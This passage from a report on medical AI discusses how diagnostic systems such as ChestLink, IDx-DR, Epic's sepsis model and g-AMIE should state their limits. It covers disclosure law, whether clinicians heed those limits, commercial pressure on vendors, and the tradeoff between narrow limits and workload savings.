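> This patient needs a doctor within 15 minutes. He is 60, coughed up about half a cup of blood this morning and is breathless at rest. He has a forty-year smoking history and has lost nine kilograms since spring. The X-ray software gave pneumonia 70%, but this result should be disregarded because the software does not check for cancer or clots. We don't know his oxygen level or whether he takes blood thinners. He is in bay 4 with a nurse.

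A clinician can read this in about 20 seconds. The unknown facts belong in it because the reader may otherwise assume that someone checked and found nothing. This is a particular risk with text-based systems. In g-AMIE's notes, the section for measurements and examination findings was often empty, and a reader cannot tell from an empty section whether the patient's pulse was normal or nobody took it.

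The message also has to reach someone who is free to act on it. If a named doctor does not confirm it within a set time, it should go to the next person automatically, and the sender remains responsible until somebody confirms. Under g-AMIE's definition, telling a particular patient with chest pain to call an ambulance would seem to count as individual advice, which has to wait for a physician. Anyone who used such a system with patients at home, outside a study, would need to exempt emergency instructions from that rule.

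### What the law requires makers to disclose

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it wrote specific rules for retinal software that cover much of a boundary statement. As Innolitics reproduces them, the label must describe the type of image, the output, and the patients and clinics in the validation study, and give the accuracy of each output with confidence intervals. It must also warn users not to screen for other diseases with the software and tell them to make sure patients get follow-up care. The maker must test whether its training enables staff to use the product properly, and specify what size of technical change could affect safety. A change that large requires a new submission to the FDA.

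These rules apply to one type of device, and much diagnostic software gets no FDA review. Another federal rule, HTI-1, covers prediction tools supplied with certified health record software. From January 2025, it required developers to show users facts including the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, and any external validation. In December 2025, the department responsible proposed dropping that requirement.

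In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions to state a device's intended purpose, target patients and contraindications. For high-risk AI systems, Article 13 of the AI Act will also require the instructions to state the measured accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health, the input data the system needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This requirement has been postponed along with the Act's rules on human oversight.

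Britain currently rules out a product like ChestLink. Nash and colleagues explain that British radiation regulations require a human to sign off every report, and that the report must take the clinical information into account. British data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions made by software alone, so a clinic that used autonomous reporting would need another way to produce reports for patients who opted out.

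None of these laws clearly requires the statement to name the facts that the system lacks. A contraindication such as pregnancy comes close, because staff must find out something that the image does not show. But the FDA's rules for retinal software do not require the label to list the questions to ask before relying on a result.

### Whether people follow stated limits

Disclosure helps only if it is complete and someone acts on it. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model reported an accuracy that was correct by Epic's definition but gave hospitals a misleading impression. Hospitals could have discovered this by testing the model on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

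A product can stay in use after its limits are published. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version of the model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked for them, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

Figures also change as people repeat them. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, cites the Danish study for a sensitivity of 99.9% and says that ChestLink reported 36.4% of normal cases. The study's own figures are 99.1% and 28.0%. The 0.8-point difference in sensitivity lowers the implied number of missed abnormalities from nine in 1,000 to one.

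There is much less evidence on whether clinicians read the instructions for AI systems. The g-AMIE experiment offers indirect evidence. Its primary care physicians had just been told explicitly not to give individual advice, but they gave some in 28.3% of their conversations. Physicians normally give advice, so the instruction went against a strong habit. Reading a score on a screen and acting on it could also become a habit, and a sentence in a manual would then do little to prevent it.

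Clinicians may start to ignore a warning that is repeated on screen. Even with the second Epic model, they would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours, and people stop paying attention to alerts like that. They will probably also ignore a reminder that appears on every chest X-ray, but are more likely to notice one that appears only when the record mentions weight loss.

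A hospital should build as many of the system's limits as it can into the software and the daily routine, and rely on staff to read about the few that remain. It can also measure whether staff apply the limits. If 5% of a clinic's patients with diabetes should be ineligible for the eye test and the clinic never turns anyone away, its staff are not asking the eligibility questions.

### Commercial pressure and unknown limits

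A company sells more software if it claims the software suits more patients. Oxipit says on its page that ChestLink could automate up to 30% of daily chest X-ray work. That may be achievable where most patients are healthy, but it is almost four times the share in the Danish hospitals. The medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*, so hospitals may increasingly encounter such products as part of a larger package.

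A company that has to pay for its product's mistakes has a reason to exclude patients for whom the product is unreliable. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, an arrangement it calls exceptional. More commonly, Nash and colleagues write, the instructions for radiology AI make the health professional responsible for every decision. Under those terms, a company can advertise a wide range of uses and then disclaim them in the manual.

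The list of exclusions could also cover almost everyone, so that any patient who was harmed would have been ineligible. A useful check is whether the hospital can run the service while obeying every exclusion. If it would have to turn away half of its ordinary patients, either the system is not ready for that hospital or the list was written to protect the company from liability.

A more fundamental difficulty is that nobody can list a limit they do not know about. Epic's developers presumably did not think of their definition of sepsis as a limit. Stating only the range that developers have tested helps with new scanners and patient groups, because they are outside that range until someone tests them. But it does not help when an unsuspected fact changes the diagnosis of patients well inside the range.

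Some limits come to light only through use, so the statement of limits needs a date, a version number and someone who collects errors and revises it. Nash and colleagues suggest random checks of the X-rays that AI has called normal, as with cleared mammograms, since voluntary reports of harm are rare. When an audit finds a missed diagnosis, whoever revises the statement should ask what question a person could have asked to reveal it. If patients on a certain drug turn up repeatedly among the errors, the statement should list that drug.

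### The cost of narrow limits

Each fact added to the list of reasons for referral sends more patients to a clinician. Suppose a statement of limits lists ten such facts, each present in 10% of patients independently of the others. Then 65% of patients have at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the software decides only about a third of the cases. With three such facts, it would decide 73%. A statement therefore has to leave out facts that seldom change the diagnosis, which means accepting some errors.

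The same choice arises when a maker sets the confidence that software needs before it calls an X-ray normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* compared two settings on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals:

| Setting | X-rays marked normal | Of these, not normal by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 314 (18.8%) | 60 (19%) |
| Vendor's default | 753 (45.1%) | 311 (41%) |

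The default would save radiologists more than twice as much reading, but four in ten of the X-rays it removed would have some abnormality. How much that matters depends on how many of those abnormalities would have changed a patient's treatment.

The mix of patients also affects the saving. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that the share of X-rays that AI could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely because some tested ordinary screening populations and others tested patients at high risk of disease. A narrow limit can therefore remove most of the benefit in a hospital full of sick patients but very little in a screening clinic. The eye test lost little of its benefit, since only 33 of 852 eligible patients failed to get a result and the software still spared most of the others a visit to a specialist.
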